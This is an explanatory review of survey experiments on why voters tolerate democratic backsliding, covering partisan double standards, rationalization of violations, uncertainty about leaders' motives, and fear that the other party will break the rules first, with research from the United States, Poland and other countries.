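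Littvay and colleagues also asked about sixteen violations in August 2020, under Trump, and again in December 2021, under Biden. Average support fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 among Democrats. The swing was largest for governing by executive order. Republican support for it fell from 71 to 27 percent, while Democratic support rose from about 30 to 52 percent (Dolan 2025, *Americans more tolerant of anti-democratic actions*). On each of the other fifteen items, a majority rejected the violation in both years.

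One possible reason is that victory makes people fonder of their party and therefore more forgiving. An experiment with 1,155 Americans tested this in October 2024, a few weeks before the presidential election. Some respondents read that their party was on course to win the presidency and both houses of Congress. Others read the same message and then wrote what they disliked about their party. A control group read something unrelated.

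The good news raised warmth toward respondents' own party by almost 4 points out of 100, and the writing task canceled the increase. This extra warmth in turn raised support for five violations, including banning protests and prosecuting journalists, by about half a point out of 100. Respondents who expected to win also saw less political gain in the violations than the control group did, which does not fit well with the idea that winners support violations because they calculate that they will benefit.

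Half a point is small compared with a gap of 16 points. Winning the White House may have a much larger effect than reading a paragraph. But the experiment shows only that fondness can contribute to the gap, and leaves most of it unexplained.

Losing can have a similar effect. In October 2023, just before a national election in Poland, researchers asked supporters of the two main parties to imagine that one of the parties had won unexpectedly. The governing party was Law and Justice, on the nationalist right, and its main rival was the centrist Civic Platform. In the scenario, election observers had found no large-scale irregularities, but about 40 percent of each party's average supporters still wanted to cancel and rerun the election if the other side had won. Among the most devoted supporters, the figure was over 50 percent for Civic Platform and nearly 80 percent for Law and Justice.

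The same team had tested a different sacrifice in November 2022, during the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Respondents read that politicians of their own party supported selling an important Polish port to a Chinese investor. For most partisans, predicted support stayed near or below 25 percent, although the text mentioned the money the sale would bring. Partisans seem more willing to follow their party on elections than on national security. Perhaps they think a foreign-owned port endangers everyone, while a rerun election hurts only the other side, but the two stories differ in too many ways to prove this. The researchers also did not assign party loyalty at random, so the most devoted partisans may differ from the rest in other respects.

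### Whether Democrats and Republicans differ

Although voters in Graham and Svolik's experiment punished both parties' violators about equally, other researchers have seen a larger problem among Republicans. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Larry Bartels described 2020 research in which large numbers of Republicans tolerated antidemocratic moves. But Trump was president at the time, and Littvay and colleagues' results show that Republicans tend to be most tolerant of such moves, and Democrats least, under a Republican president. Averaged over 2020 and 2021, support for the sixteen violations was 34.1 percent among Republicans and 31.1 percent among Democrats.

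Teas (2025), in *Partisan or Principled?*, tested three rival hypotheses with 2,352 Americans. Both parties might be equally willing to excuse whatever helps them. Republicans might be less committed to democratic norms in general. Or the parties might care about different parts of democracy, with Democrats prioritizing access to the vote and Republicans the security of elections.

Petrova (2026) describes the two experiments in *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party*. In the first, 980 people read three stories about officials. One official drastically shortened the mail-in voting period, another ignored warnings about hacked voting machines, and a third vetoed a popular bill passed by the other party. Each act helped the respondent's party, hurt it or had no stated effect on it. Members of both parties objected less when the act helped their party.

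But Republicans objected less than Democrats to the limits on mail-in voting, even when nobody was said to gain from them. Their opposition also dropped more sharply when their party benefited. They called the violations that helped their party fairer, but not more democratic, so at least some of them could tell that an act was undemocratic and accept it anyway.

In the second experiment, 1,372 people each read about either a governor who cut election funding so that polling places closed or a president who labeled a domestic political group a terrorist organization, which barred its members from office. This time Democrats and Republicans responded almost identically. If Republicans were less committed to democracy across the board, the gap should have appeared again. The polling-place result also counts against the third hypothesis, because that story too concerns access to the vote. Teas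 concludes that mail-in voting is a special case, probably because politicians have fought over it for years, and that otherwise Democrats and Republicans excuse their own side to the same degree.

A survey described in Dartmouth's *Americans Support Democratic Norms, Elected Officials Don't* (2024) fits this conclusion. In it, 8.8 percent of Republicans and 9.2 percent of Democrats supported reducing polling stations in areas where the other party dominates.

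One of the remaining exceptions is serious. Littvay and colleagues found that Republicans were more willing than Democrats to accept candidates who reject election results, whichever party held the presidency, and that they became even more willing after Trump's defeat. (Democrats were consistently keener on changing the size of the Supreme Court.) Republican leaders had campaigned hard on this subject, as they had on mail-in voting, so the difference may reflect what supporters heard from them rather than a weaker attachment to democracy. But if a president refused to leave office, the attitude would still be dangerous, whatever its origin.

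If both parties' voters forgive their own side to the same degree, the party whose leaders commit more violations will benefit more from that forgiveness. Littvay and colleagues cite a 2019 expert rating of how far each party undermined liberal democratic principles, on a scale from 0 to 10. The Republican Party scored about 8 and the Democratic Party about 2.

Party averages may also hide differences within each party. *Polarized Attitudes and Anti-Democratic Orientation* draws on psychological accounts in which conservatives are especially antidemocratic whatever their party. On that view, conservative Democrats would be the Democrats least committed to democracy. The trade-off explanation predicts instead that they would be the most willing to desert an undemocratic politician from their own party, because they agree with the party least and so have the least to lose.

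### Whether dislike of the other party is to blame

People who dislike the other party more also tend to be less principled about democracy. Gallup found that highly polarized partisans in both parties tolerated violations more than others did. PsyPost's *Voters from both parties largely agree on how to punish acts* describes a similar pattern for political violence, with people who strongly disliked the other party recommending harsher sentences for opponents and lighter ones for allies. Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues (2021), in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms*, treat the dislike as a cause. But people might instead pick up both the dislike and the tolerance from combative politicians they follow, for example, which would produce the same correlation.

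Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, changed how much respondents disliked the other party and measured the effects. In four of their five surveys, respondents played a game with someone they believed to be a supporter of the other party. This player received some money and could send part of it to the respondent. The researchers tripled whatever was sent, and the respondent then decided how much to return. The other player sent some respondents a large share in all three rounds and sent others nothing. Respondents believed that this player had trusted or distrusted them mainly because of their party.

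Being trusted greatly improved people's feelings about the other party's supporters and made them more comfortable with the idea of meeting them. It did not change their support for democratic norms, their choices in stories where their party could gain by breaking a norm, or their loyalty to their own party's representative in Congress after they learned how he had really voted. In the fifth survey, Broockman and colleagues corrected respondents' false beliefs about the other party and asked them to think of a friend who supports it. This also had no effect on their support for norms.

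The treatments mainly reduced dislike, so the experiments provide little evidence about what a further rise in dislike would do. The experiments also measured effects immediately, whereas years of hostility might change attitudes slowly. Finally, the treatments changed feelings about the other party but not about one's own, and it was feelings about one's own party that mattered in the 2024 experiment on winning.

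The most direct reply comes from outside the United States. Eelco Harteveld, Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues surveyed about 18,000 people in nine democracies and asked a third of them to list at least three things that supporters of their favorite and least favorite parties have in common. According to the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, the exercise warmed participants' feelings toward opponents by 3 to 10 points out of 100. They also became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles. Berntzen concludes that too much polarization is dangerous.

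The detailed results are more mixed. Across the nine countries combined, respondents became more supportive of universal suffrage and of the disliked party's right to stand in elections. But they did not become less willing to condone rule-breaking by politicians, the attitude closest to forgiving a violation. In Italy, several effects went in the wrong direction.

In the United States the exercise had no detectable effect on attitudes to democracy. Berntzen suggests that American hostility may have become too high for an experiment to reduce. That can't be the whole explanation, because Broockman and colleagues reduced it considerably and attitudes to democracy still did not change. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, a review (Druckman, Green and Iyengar, 2023), also finds little evidence of a direct link in the United States and points to political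 elites and other causes.

So dislike of the other party probably does little to create a double standard, at least among Americans. It could still keep an undemocratic leader in office by making the alternative look worse. If Ruth came to rate the Republican at 6 instead of 2, she would desert the Democrat without changing her mind about the newspaper ban. Broockman and colleagues' test of accountability would not have detected this effect, because they asked respondents whether they approved of their own representative and did not make them choose between him and a candidate of the other party.

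## When voters do not see a violation

Ruth knows that barring critical newspapers from the state capitol is undemocratic, and she votes for her party's candidate anyway. Nora, another hypothetical Democrat, doesn't think the ban is undemocratic. She reasons that those newspapers print lies and that people who believe lies can't choose freely, so keeping the reporters out protects democracy. If a Republican kept out liberal newspapers on the same grounds, she would call it censorship.

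Nora sees no trade-off, because she thinks she is getting both democracy and the policies she wants. In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2023) argues that such voters are common. He thinks many people *rationalize*, meaning they adjust their idea of what is democratic until it fits the policies they like. In his view, most earlier researchers had assumed that people who back an undemocratic politician know the politician is undemocratic.

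### Separating the conduct from the policy

In October and November 2020, Krishnarajan showed about 3,300 Americans short stories about an unnamed senator. He independently varied whether the senator pursued a left-wing or a right-wing policy and whether the senator broke a democratic rule while doing so. The stories did not mention the senator's party. One of them, about the health insurance law known as Obamacare, came in four versions:

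| | Ordinary conduct | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing policy | Holds a press conference in favor of Obamacare | Does the same, but bars all journalists from conservative newspapers |
| Right-wing policy | Holds a press conference in favor of abolishing Obamacare | Does the same, but bars all journalists from liberal newspapers |

Each respondent read four stories. The violations ranged from small ones, such as false statements in a campaign ad, to sweeping ones, such as a proposal to ban union leaders (or business leaders, in the left-wing version) from running for Congress for ten years. Respondents first said whether they approved of the senator's behavior, so they could express their feelings about the policy before judging its effect on democracy. They then rated that effect from 1 (much less democratic) to 5 (much more democratic) and explained their rating in their own words.

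The ratings depended heavily on policy. At the left and right ends of the sample, people rated ordinary conduct about 1 point higher when it served a policy they liked than when it served one they disliked. The largest possible gap is 4 points. When the senator broke a rule, the gap was 0.5 to 0.6 points. The percentages who chose the harshest answer, "much less democratic," were as follows:

| | Ordinary conduct for a disliked policy | Violation for a disliked policy | Violation for a favored policy |
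|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing respondents | 46 | 62 | 36 |
| Right-wing respondents | 48 | 51 | 27 |

Both groups condemned ordinary politics by their opponents more often than they condemned violations that served their own policies. Right-wing respondents hardly distinguished between a left-wing senator who kept the rules and one who broke them.

Krishnarajan estimates that 66 percent of Americans don't acknowledge that a violation they agree with is less democratic than ordinary conduct they disagree with. This estimate is probably too high, because it is based on average ratings at each point of a left-right scale and counts everyone at the points where the average shows this bias. Some of those people may have judged strictly by the rules while others judged only by policy.

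Some respondents were probably also expressing dislike of the policy rather than judging its effect on democracy, given that almost half of a group said that an ordinary press conference or dinner makes the country *much* less democratic. Krishnarajan tried to guard against this by asking respondents, before the stories, to pick the feature of democracy that mattered most to them. Most chose free and fair elections, civil liberties or political equality. After each story, they also rated the senator's effect on that feature. The biases remained, even when the violation damaged the feature a respondent had picked. So respondents were probably not just using a broader definition of democracy, but they could still have used the second rating to express anger at the policy.

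In their written explanations, people whose ratings followed the rules tended to use words such as "speech," "protest," "prohibit" and "vote." Rationalizers wrote more about immigration, taxes and Obamacare, or about the country and its people. Krishnarajan infers that some of them ignored the violation and judged only the policy, while others judged whether the act was good for the country instead of whether it was democratic. But people wrote after choosing a rating, so their explanations may be afterthoughts. Someone who had skimmed past the violation would also write about immigration.

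If skimming were the main cause, however, policy should have mattered less when the violation was blatant, but it mattered more for the sweeping proposals than for the small violations. This comparison is imperfect because the sweeping proposals also differed more between their left-wing and right-wing versions. A person could sincerely believe that banning union leaders from Congress silences more citizens than banning business leaders does.

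In February 2021 Krishnarajan repeated the core of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies, including the United States. The biases were nearly twice as large as in the first survey. He suspects they were smaller in the first survey because the 2020 presidential campaign had made Americans unusually alert to violations. The pattern held in most countries, but not among right-wing respondents in Taiwan and Tunisia, and results from Israel were inconsistent.

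In most of the 22 countries, more than half of those who read about a violation that advanced policies they favored did not call it undemocratic. This share was lowest in Denmark and Norway and highest in India, where Krishnarajan suspects the survey may have been poor. The Czech Republic, Mexico and Hungary were also near the top. Voters who rationalize may make backsliding easier, or people may learn to rationalize when their leaders keep breaking rules, but a single survey per country can't show which.

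Krishnarajan tested the effect of policy and left open whether party loyalty works the same way. Aarslew's and Teas's results suggest it may not, since at least some partisans in their experiments recognized their own side's violations.

### Voters who mean something else by democracy

Oskar doesn't object to the newspaper ban either, but unlike Nora, whose standard changes with who benefits, he would accept it from a politician of any party. He has always believed that whoever wins an election should govern without interference from the press.

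For *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding*, Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen surveyed people in Poland in the summer of 2021, looking for voters like Oskar. Law and Justice had governed for almost six years by then and had taken control of public media. The researchers asked how essential various features are to democracy and used the answers to give each respondent three scores. The liberal score measures support for equal rights and limits on the government. The majoritarian score measures the belief that whatever an elected majority decides is democratic. The authoritarian score measures the belief that a political system earns its legitimacy by keeping order. A person can score high on more than one.

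The final sample of 1,979 people each made twelve choices between two candidates for the lower house of parliament. Besides a party and policies, each candidate had a position on judges and one on public media:

| | Who should choose judges | What public media should do |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | The parties, by consensus | Report independently |
| Majoritarian | The government | Justify government policy to the public |
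| Authoritarian | The leader of the ruling party | Defend government policy against criticism |

These positions are deliberately mild because backsliding governments tend to move in small steps. On average, respondents still preferred candidates with liberal positions. Each respondent also rated 24 candidates, so Wunsch and colleagues could estimate how much each position mattered to each person, which Graham and Svolik's average punishment can't show.

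The liberal score made the largest difference. When a consistently liberal candidate faced a consistently non-liberal one, the liberal candidate's vote share was about 25 percentage points higher among the most liberal respondents than among the least liberal. Strongly liberal respondents were also more willing to abandon a non-liberal candidate of their own party for a liberal from another.

People with high authoritarian scores did not reward authoritarian candidates to the same extent. Support for a fully authoritarian candidate rose by about 10 points from the lowest scores to the highest, but never exceeded 40 percent. Support for a fully majoritarian candidate rose only from just below half to just above it as the majoritarian score increased. Once the researchers accounted for party preference and social background, people with higher majoritarian scores were more tolerant of political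 control over judges, but not of political control over the media. The authoritarian score did not predict tolerance of either kind of control.

Few of these Poles seem to have wanted a candidate *because* he would control the courts. Those with weak liberal convictions mostly gave court control little weight and chose for other reasons. The penalty δ seems to vary from voter to voter, contrary to Graham and Svolik's model.

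The governing party does not seem to have shaped its supporters' views of democracy. Party preference explained only 1.5 to 3.5 percent of the variation in each score, and surveys from before and after Law and Justice took power in 2015 showed no shift toward non-liberal views among its supporters. But if the parties' supporters think so similarly about democracy, these views can't explain much of why one party's voters stand by an undemocratic government and another's oppose it. They better explain which of a party's own supporters desert it.

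Oskar's view does not seem to dominate in Poland or Germany. In *The Democracy I Like*, Kaftan and Gessler found that people in both countries objected more to proposals that would weaken liberal institutions than to those that would weaken majority rule.

### Knowing the rule and excusing the case

Most of Graham and Svolik's respondents correctly labeled the violations when they rated a list of practices beforehand, so it seems that few voters fail to see a violation.

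It does make voters like Oskar an unlikely explanation for the American results, because he would have called many of those practices democratic. He may be more common in Poland, where the experiment used milder positions. But Nora would have passed the test, because the list did not include a candidate she liked or a policy she wanted, so she had no reason to make excuses. Krishnarajan's respondents also knew the rules in general: most defined democracy by its procedures, and on average they rated violations as less democratic than ordinary conduct.

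The results are therefore compatible if people know a rule in the abstract but apply it leniently when it gets in their way. The amount of leniency is also similar. Among Krishnarajan's left-wing respondents, the share who judged a violation most harshly was 42 percent smaller when it served their policies (36 percent instead of 62). Among right-wing respondents, it was 47 percent smaller. Graham and Svolik estimated that voters drop about 48 percent of the penalty for a co-partisan. The match may be a coincidence, since Krishnarajan's figures concern judgments about policy while Graham and Svolik's estimate concerns votes and parties. But rationalization could plausibly explain much of the leniency in the votes.

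Failure to see a violation can't account for all of voters' loyalty to their own side. About a third of the people in Krishnarajan's experiment chose the harshest answer even when the violation served policies they favored, and in an election they would face Ruth's dilemma.

Voters punished undemocratic positions less in Graham and Svolik's more realistic contests, but this doesn't show how many voters resemble Ruth and how many resemble Nora. When candidates are further apart on policy, Ruth has more to lose by switching, and Nora has a stronger motive to find excuses. A better test would be to ask people, right after they vote, whether their candidate's position was undemocratic, and compare their answers with what they said about the same practice weeks earlier.

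### Leaders who claim to be saving democracy

Leaders often claim that their undemocratic acts serve democracy. In 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru carried out a *self-coup*, an illegal seizure of extra power by a leader who lawfully holds office, and presented it as the start of a search for real democracy. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in 2024, he said he was protecting "freedom, democracy, and constitutional order."

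Bor and Mazepus (2026), in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, tested whether such claims persuade people. In the days before the November 2024 presidential election, 3,008 Americans read a mock news article about a state election law. The law let the state's top election official appoint special commissioners in any county suspected of fraud and order new elections after finding any wrongdoing. Depending on the version, either Democrats or Republicans had passed the law, and their spokesperson declined to comment, cited the party's mandate from the voters, or said the law was needed to stop fraud by the other party. In every version, an opposing politician and a non-partisan organization criticized the law.

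Respondents rated their support for the law 10 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, when their own party had passed it. The justifications made almost no difference. The appeal to a mandate raised support by 0.4 points and the warning about the other party raised it by 1 point, and the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than about 4 points.

Many respondents missed basic facts in the article. Only 56 percent could say which party had passed the law, and 59 percent could identify the justification. Among attentive readers, the justifications raised support by 5 or 6 points and party raised it by 27, but these readers may differ from the rest in other ways.

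Bor and Mazepus therefore made the justification harder to miss in a second experiment, with 2,000 people in Poland between December 2024 and February 2025. The article this time was about a law that would give the government more control over public media. The party sponsoring the law was either the one a respondent liked most or the one they liked least. Anyone who failed a question about the article had to read it again.

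Support was 20 points higher when respondents' favorite party was responsible. On average, the warning about the other party added 4 points and the appeal to a mandate had no clear effect. Respondents ignored both justifications when they came from the party they disliked. The appeal to a mandate added about 6 points and the warning about 8 when they came from respondents' favorite party.

The American experiment may understate the effect of an excuse, because the final question described the law to everyone, including the control group, as a bill "passed to prevent fraud in elections." Respondents also read the justification only once and alongside criticism, while a leader who controls the media can repeat it for years without a reply. Bor and Mazepus cite other research which found that appeals to majority rule did increase support for undemocratic reforms in Britain and Spain.

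Still, the party gap appeared even when the spokesperson said nothing. This fits Krishnarajan's account quite well, since people who make up their own excuses hardly need the leader to provide them.

### Voters who can't tell what a leader intends

Even a careful and impartial voter can misjudge a reform, because its danger may depend on what the government does next. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models this situation. A government carries out a reform that could later help it violate the rule of law. Citizens then decide whether to replace the government, without knowing whether it sincerely believes in the reform or is a *closet autocrat* that wants to escape all control.

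Sincere reformers and closet autocrats both make big changes in government, as Nalepa explained in a talk reported in The Stanford Daily's *‘Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,’ professor says*. Only the closet autocrat goes on to abuse the new powers. For example, a government that replaces many senior judges may sincerely want to remove those who served under a former dictatorship, or it may want courts that obey it. Voters see the same reform in either case and learn the government's motive only after reelecting it.

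An invented example shows how citizens who oppose autocracy can end up supporting it. A voter gains 2 units by reelecting a sincere government instead of switching to the opposition, but loses 10 units by reelecting a closet autocrat. If she thinks the government is a closet autocrat with probability *p*, her expected gain from reelecting it is

2(1 − *p*) − 10*p*

This is positive when *p* is below one sixth, or about 17 percent. If she puts the probability at 10 percent, she reelects the government, even though she would vote out any government she knew to be autocratic. If her estimate is right, one in ten such decisions keeps a closet autocrat in power.

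She may learn nothing from seeing the reform. If both kinds of government would certainly carry it out, her estimate stays at 10 percent. If a closet autocrat certainly would but a sincere government would only half the time, her estimate rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18 percent, which is just enough for her to vote the government out. A closet autocrat should therefore prefer reforms that a sincere government might also want.

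Polarization makes her more willing to take the risk. If she disliked the opposition's policies more, so that a sincere government was worth 3 units to her instead of 2, she would tolerate a probability of up to 3/13, or 23 percent, and would reelect the government despite the warning sign.

*Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability* (Chiopris and Nalepa, 2024) describes an experiment around Poland's 2019 elections. When people were unsure of a government's intentions, those with less exposure to democratic rule were more likely to reelect one that made sweeping changes. This supports the model but also suggests that uncertainty affects some people more than others. Researchers can't randomly assign people a past under democracy or dictatorship, so the difference could have other causes, such as age.

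Emergencies create a similar problem, because a well-meaning government may also need to restrict freedoms. In *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*, Jelnov and Senkov model a government responding to a crisis when both citizens and the opposition are unsure of its motives. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), even people who work to protect democracy often disagree about whether a seemingly legal step threatens it. Uses of AI that the public can't observe would be even harder to judge.

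But uncertainty explains a leader's first reelection better than his third. Each further step makes a sincere motive less believable, and Hungarians kept reelecting Orbán even as they heard years of warnings about him.

Voters may also knowingly keep such a leader in office. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Luo and Przeworski in which voters can see the leader tilting elections in his favor. These voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a bad government with a better one. If they like the leader's policies enough, or expect most challengers to be much worse, they see little use in being able to replace him and keep supporting him as he makes himself harder to remove. They may be unable to vote him out by the time a better challenger appears.

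## Fear that the other side will break the rules first

Paula, another hypothetical Democrat, knows that the newspaper ban is undemocratic and would prefer that neither party shut out reporters. But she is sure that the Republicans will shut out liberal newspapers as soon as they win, so she wants her own party to act while it can. Unlike Ruth, who votes for the Democrat in spite of the ban, Paula supports the ban itself.

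Braley, Lenz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* that many people help to undermine a democracy they value because they fear the other side will undermine it first. They took the idea from research on war, where a country that prefers peace may still attack first if it expects an attack. They call the domestic version a "subversion dilemma."

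### When it pays to strike first

In an invented example, Democrats and Republicans each choose between backing leaders who keep the rules and leaders who break them. The table shows how good each outcome is for the Democrats, and the Republicans' payoffs mirror theirs:

| | Republicans keep the rules | Republicans break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats keep the rules | 10 | 0 |
| Democrats break the rules | 8 | 4 |

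Each side does best when both keep the rules, with a payoff of 10. A side that breaks them alone gains power but damages a democracy it values, so its payoff is 8. A side does worst when it keeps the rules while the other breaks them.

If Paula thinks the Republicans will break the rules with probability *q*, she expects 10(1 − *q*) from keeping the rules and 8(1 − *q*) + 4*q* from breaking them. Keeping them is better when *q* is below one third.

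Suppose the true probability is 20 percent. Keeping the rules is then worth 8 to her and breaking them 7.2, so she should keep them. If she wrongly believes the probability is 70 percent, keeping them seems worth only 3 and breaking them 5.2, so she wants her party to break them first, even though she values democracy just as much as before. If the Republicans make the same mistake, both sides break the rules and get 4 instead of 10, and each will take the other's conduct as proof that it was right to worry.

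Reassurance can only work on people who would rather see both sides keep the rules than see their own side get away with breaking them. Game theorists call their situation an *assurance game*. Braley and colleagues compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, but strictly speaking that is a different game, in which each side does better by breaking the rules whatever the other side does. The same would be true for Paula if getting away with breaking the rules were worth 12 to her instead of 8, and no information about the Republicans could then change her mind.

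Reassurance may also fail when the stakes are high. If Paula feared unchecked Republican rule so much that the 0 in the table became −6, she would keep the rules only if *q* were below one sixth. Even if she learned that the true figure was 20 percent, she would break the rules first.

### What happens when people learn the truth

Braley and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans about seven violations, including ignoring court rulings by the other party's judges and closing polling stations in towns that support the other party. *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (Druckman 2022) reports that respondents, on average, thought members of the other party would be willing to commit more than five of the seven. The real average was about 1.35. Democrats and Republicans overestimated by nearly the same amount. The more respondents overestimated, the more willing they were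 to undermine democracy themselves, even after Braley and colleagues accounted for policy views, attachment to their own party and dislike of the other one.

This correlation could also arise because people who want to break the rules have a reason to believe that everyone does. Braley and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they told some respondents, after each of the seven questions, how members of the other party had actually answered. These respondents' own support for the violations fell by about 25 percent. They also became less likely to vote for undemocratic candidates and felt warmer toward the other party. One participant in the research complained to the ethics board that the team was spreading Republican propaganda.

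The correction also works in a country with more than two large parties. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025), in *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, repeated the experiment in Germany with few changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to subvert democratic norms averaged 0.25 in the control group and 0.19 among people who received the correction. The difference was 0.4 standard deviations, 8 percent more than in the original experiment. The two groups still overlap heavily. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person who received the correction is less willing to subvert norms than a random person in the control group about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the correction did nothing.

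The largest test had a similar result. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) chose 25 of the 252 treatments that researchers and activists had proposed and tried them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. Only six detectably lowered support for undemocratic practices, and Braley and colleagues' correction lowered it most. It reduced average support from 26.5 by 5.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, a fall of 22 percent.

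### Why the effect may not survive outside a survey

The improvement fades quickly. Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 of their participants again about two weeks later. Among the treatments that had worked at first, the effect on support for undemocratic practices had shrunk to 7 percent of its original size, which would reduce a 5.8-point drop to 0.4 points. The effect on willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates of one's own party lasted better, with 42 percent remaining.

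In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue of their choice with an AI chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to speak as a supporter of either the participant's own party or the other party, and to either share or oppose the participant's position.

Talking to someone from the other party who agreed with them helped participants most. Before the conversation, they rated their own party an average of 47.5 points warmer than the other party. Afterward, that gap was 5.3 points smaller than among people who had talked to someone from their own party who agreed with them. They also thought the two parties were closer together on the issue, by 9.6 points out of 100. At least four weeks later, neither difference was detectable.

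Even a lasting effect of this kind might not calm Paula. She could learn that some Republicans share her opinion of tariffs and still expect them to reject an election they had lost. In Voelkel and colleagues' experiment, a treatment's effect on dislike of the other party was only weakly correlated (0.25) with its effect on support for undemocratic practices. Three treatments reduced dislike but increased support for undemocratic practices.

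In politics, moreover, somebody will usually dispute good news about the other party. Druckman tested what happens then with 1,384 American partisans in July 2022. All of them guessed how the average member of the other party felt about seven violations, and then gave their own views. In between, some saw the other party's real answers, either alone or followed by a short message that undercut them:

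| What respondents read before giving their own views | Average support for the violations (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 27.9 |
| The correction | 18.0 |
| The correction, and a warning that polls are unreliable | 26.1 |
| The correction, and evidence that the other party's supporters tolerate violations | 24.4 |

The warning about polls removed about four fifths of the correction's effect, and the contrary evidence removed about two thirds. Any politician could issue such a warning, since it only pointed out how badly the polls had performed in the 2020 presidential election.

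The contrary evidence came from Graham and Svolik's experiment. Respondents read that more than 95 percent of the other party's supporters would vote for a candidate who took undemocratic positions. The exact figure is uncertain, but the message is broadly right, which is a problem for anyone who wants to correct people's fears. Most supporters of either party oppose violations, but most would still vote for a violator from their own side. In Voelkel and colleagues' control group, support for undemocratic practices averaged 26.5 points, while willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates from one's own party averaged 52.5.

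The correction gives Paula information only about the voters. She may be wrong about what Republican voters want but still right that they would not stop a Republican governor from shutting out reporters.

Politicians may be a better audience for such corrections, since they commit the violations. In *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*, Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) report a similar trial with state legislators. The legislators' support for undemocratic practices fell by 31 percent, from a starting level well below the public's. But legislators hear from their own side every day about what the other party is planning, and those messages could outweigh a single correction.

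### Evidence that fear is not the reason

Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, doubt that these beliefs matter much. They surveyed 9,810 American partisans repeatedly over a year. The same person's guesses about the other party often moved by 16 to 23 percentage points between surveys, according to *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), a summary of the research. Hostility toward the other party was much steadier. Dias and colleagues infer that the beliefs are too unstable to be an important cause of hostile attitudes, and that for many people ordinary fluctuation would outweigh the effect of a correction within a month.

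Their experiments directly contradict Braley and colleagues. When respondents learned how the other party's supporters really felt about undemocratic practices, they revised their guesses, but their own support for such practices did not change. Other respondents saw and believed false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had thought, but their own support did not change either. If fear of the other side were a strong motive, the false statistics should have made them more willing to break the rules.

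Small samples are an unlikely explanation. The three experiments had 2,846 participants in total, enough to detect an effect as large as the German one. Dias and colleagues also reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and found only weak evidence that corrections work.

Part of the disagreement is probably because the researchers counted different things as a correction. Some of Dias and colleagues' messages concerned the other party's demographics or policy views, and there is little reason for these to affect anyone's opinion of closing polling stations. Voelkel and colleagues likewise expect a correction to change only attitudes related to its content.

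The way researchers measure success may explain more. In Druckman's version of the experiment, respondents guess how opponents would answer some questions, see the real answers, and then answer the same questions themselves. Someone who has just read that even the other side mostly rejects a practice may report less support for it because that seems the respectable answer. Such a reaction would be large at first, disappear within days, and weaken as soon as someone cast doubt on the poll, which is roughly what happened. It does not explain as well why people also became less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates, or why part of that effect lasted for two weeks. Nor does it explain why Dias and colleagues found no change when the question did match the correction, and that conflict is unresolved.

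Voelkel and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt that fear is the main motive. One of their treatments told people that their own party dominated American politics and would continue to do so. If people support violations because they fear what the other side will do in power, this should have lowered their support for undemocratic practices, but support rose. It also rose among people who learned that their opponents would not accept disasters, such as large numbers of COVID-19 deaths, as the price of winning an election. Different political groups drove these reactions, so a single explanation is unlikely, but reassurance in general doesn't reduce support for violations the way Braley and colleagues' specific correction does.

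The link is modest even where it appears. Among participants in Druckman's experiment who received no correction, the correlation between their beliefs about the other party and their own support for violations was 0.25. Those beliefs therefore account for about 6 percent of the variation in support. The true share could be higher, because people's guesses about the other party change so much from one survey to the next that they are a noisy measure of fear.

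### Retaliation

Paula wants to strike first because she predicts that the other side will break the rules. Many more people may be willing to retaliate once the other side has actually broken one. That willingness can protect democracy, because a party that expects retaliation has less to gain from a violation. But if each side believes the other started it, retaliation can keep the conflict going indefinitely.

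Lupu, Rau and Zechmeister (2025), in *Public Tolerance for Anti-Democratic Behavior*, studied how people react to *constitutional hardball*, which means pushing against the limits of the law to gain an advantage, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. In July 2023 they asked 1,500 Americans about several such moves without naming a party. Half of the respondents to each question also read that the other side had done something similar first. The share who called the move somewhat or very justified rose in each of these cases:

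| The move | No earlier offense | After an earlier offense |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing districts to win more seats | 24 percent | 37 percent |
| Expanding the courts to appoint allies | 31 percent | 38 percent |
| Ignoring court rulings, because the other party had packed the courts | 24 percent | 32 percent |

The share of people who said redrawing districts was democratic also rose, from 29 to 36 percent. This resembles Nora's reasoning, except that her excuse is a policy she likes rather than the opponent's conduct.

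The excuse worked at least as well on independents as on partisans. Independents became 13 points more likely to call court-packing justified when the other side had done it first, while Democrats and Republicans did not change detectably. Independents had been much stricter than partisans without the excuse, but the gap narrowed or disappeared once it was available. So even if swing voters punish violations that loyal partisans tolerate, they may stop when a party can point to an earlier offense by its rival.

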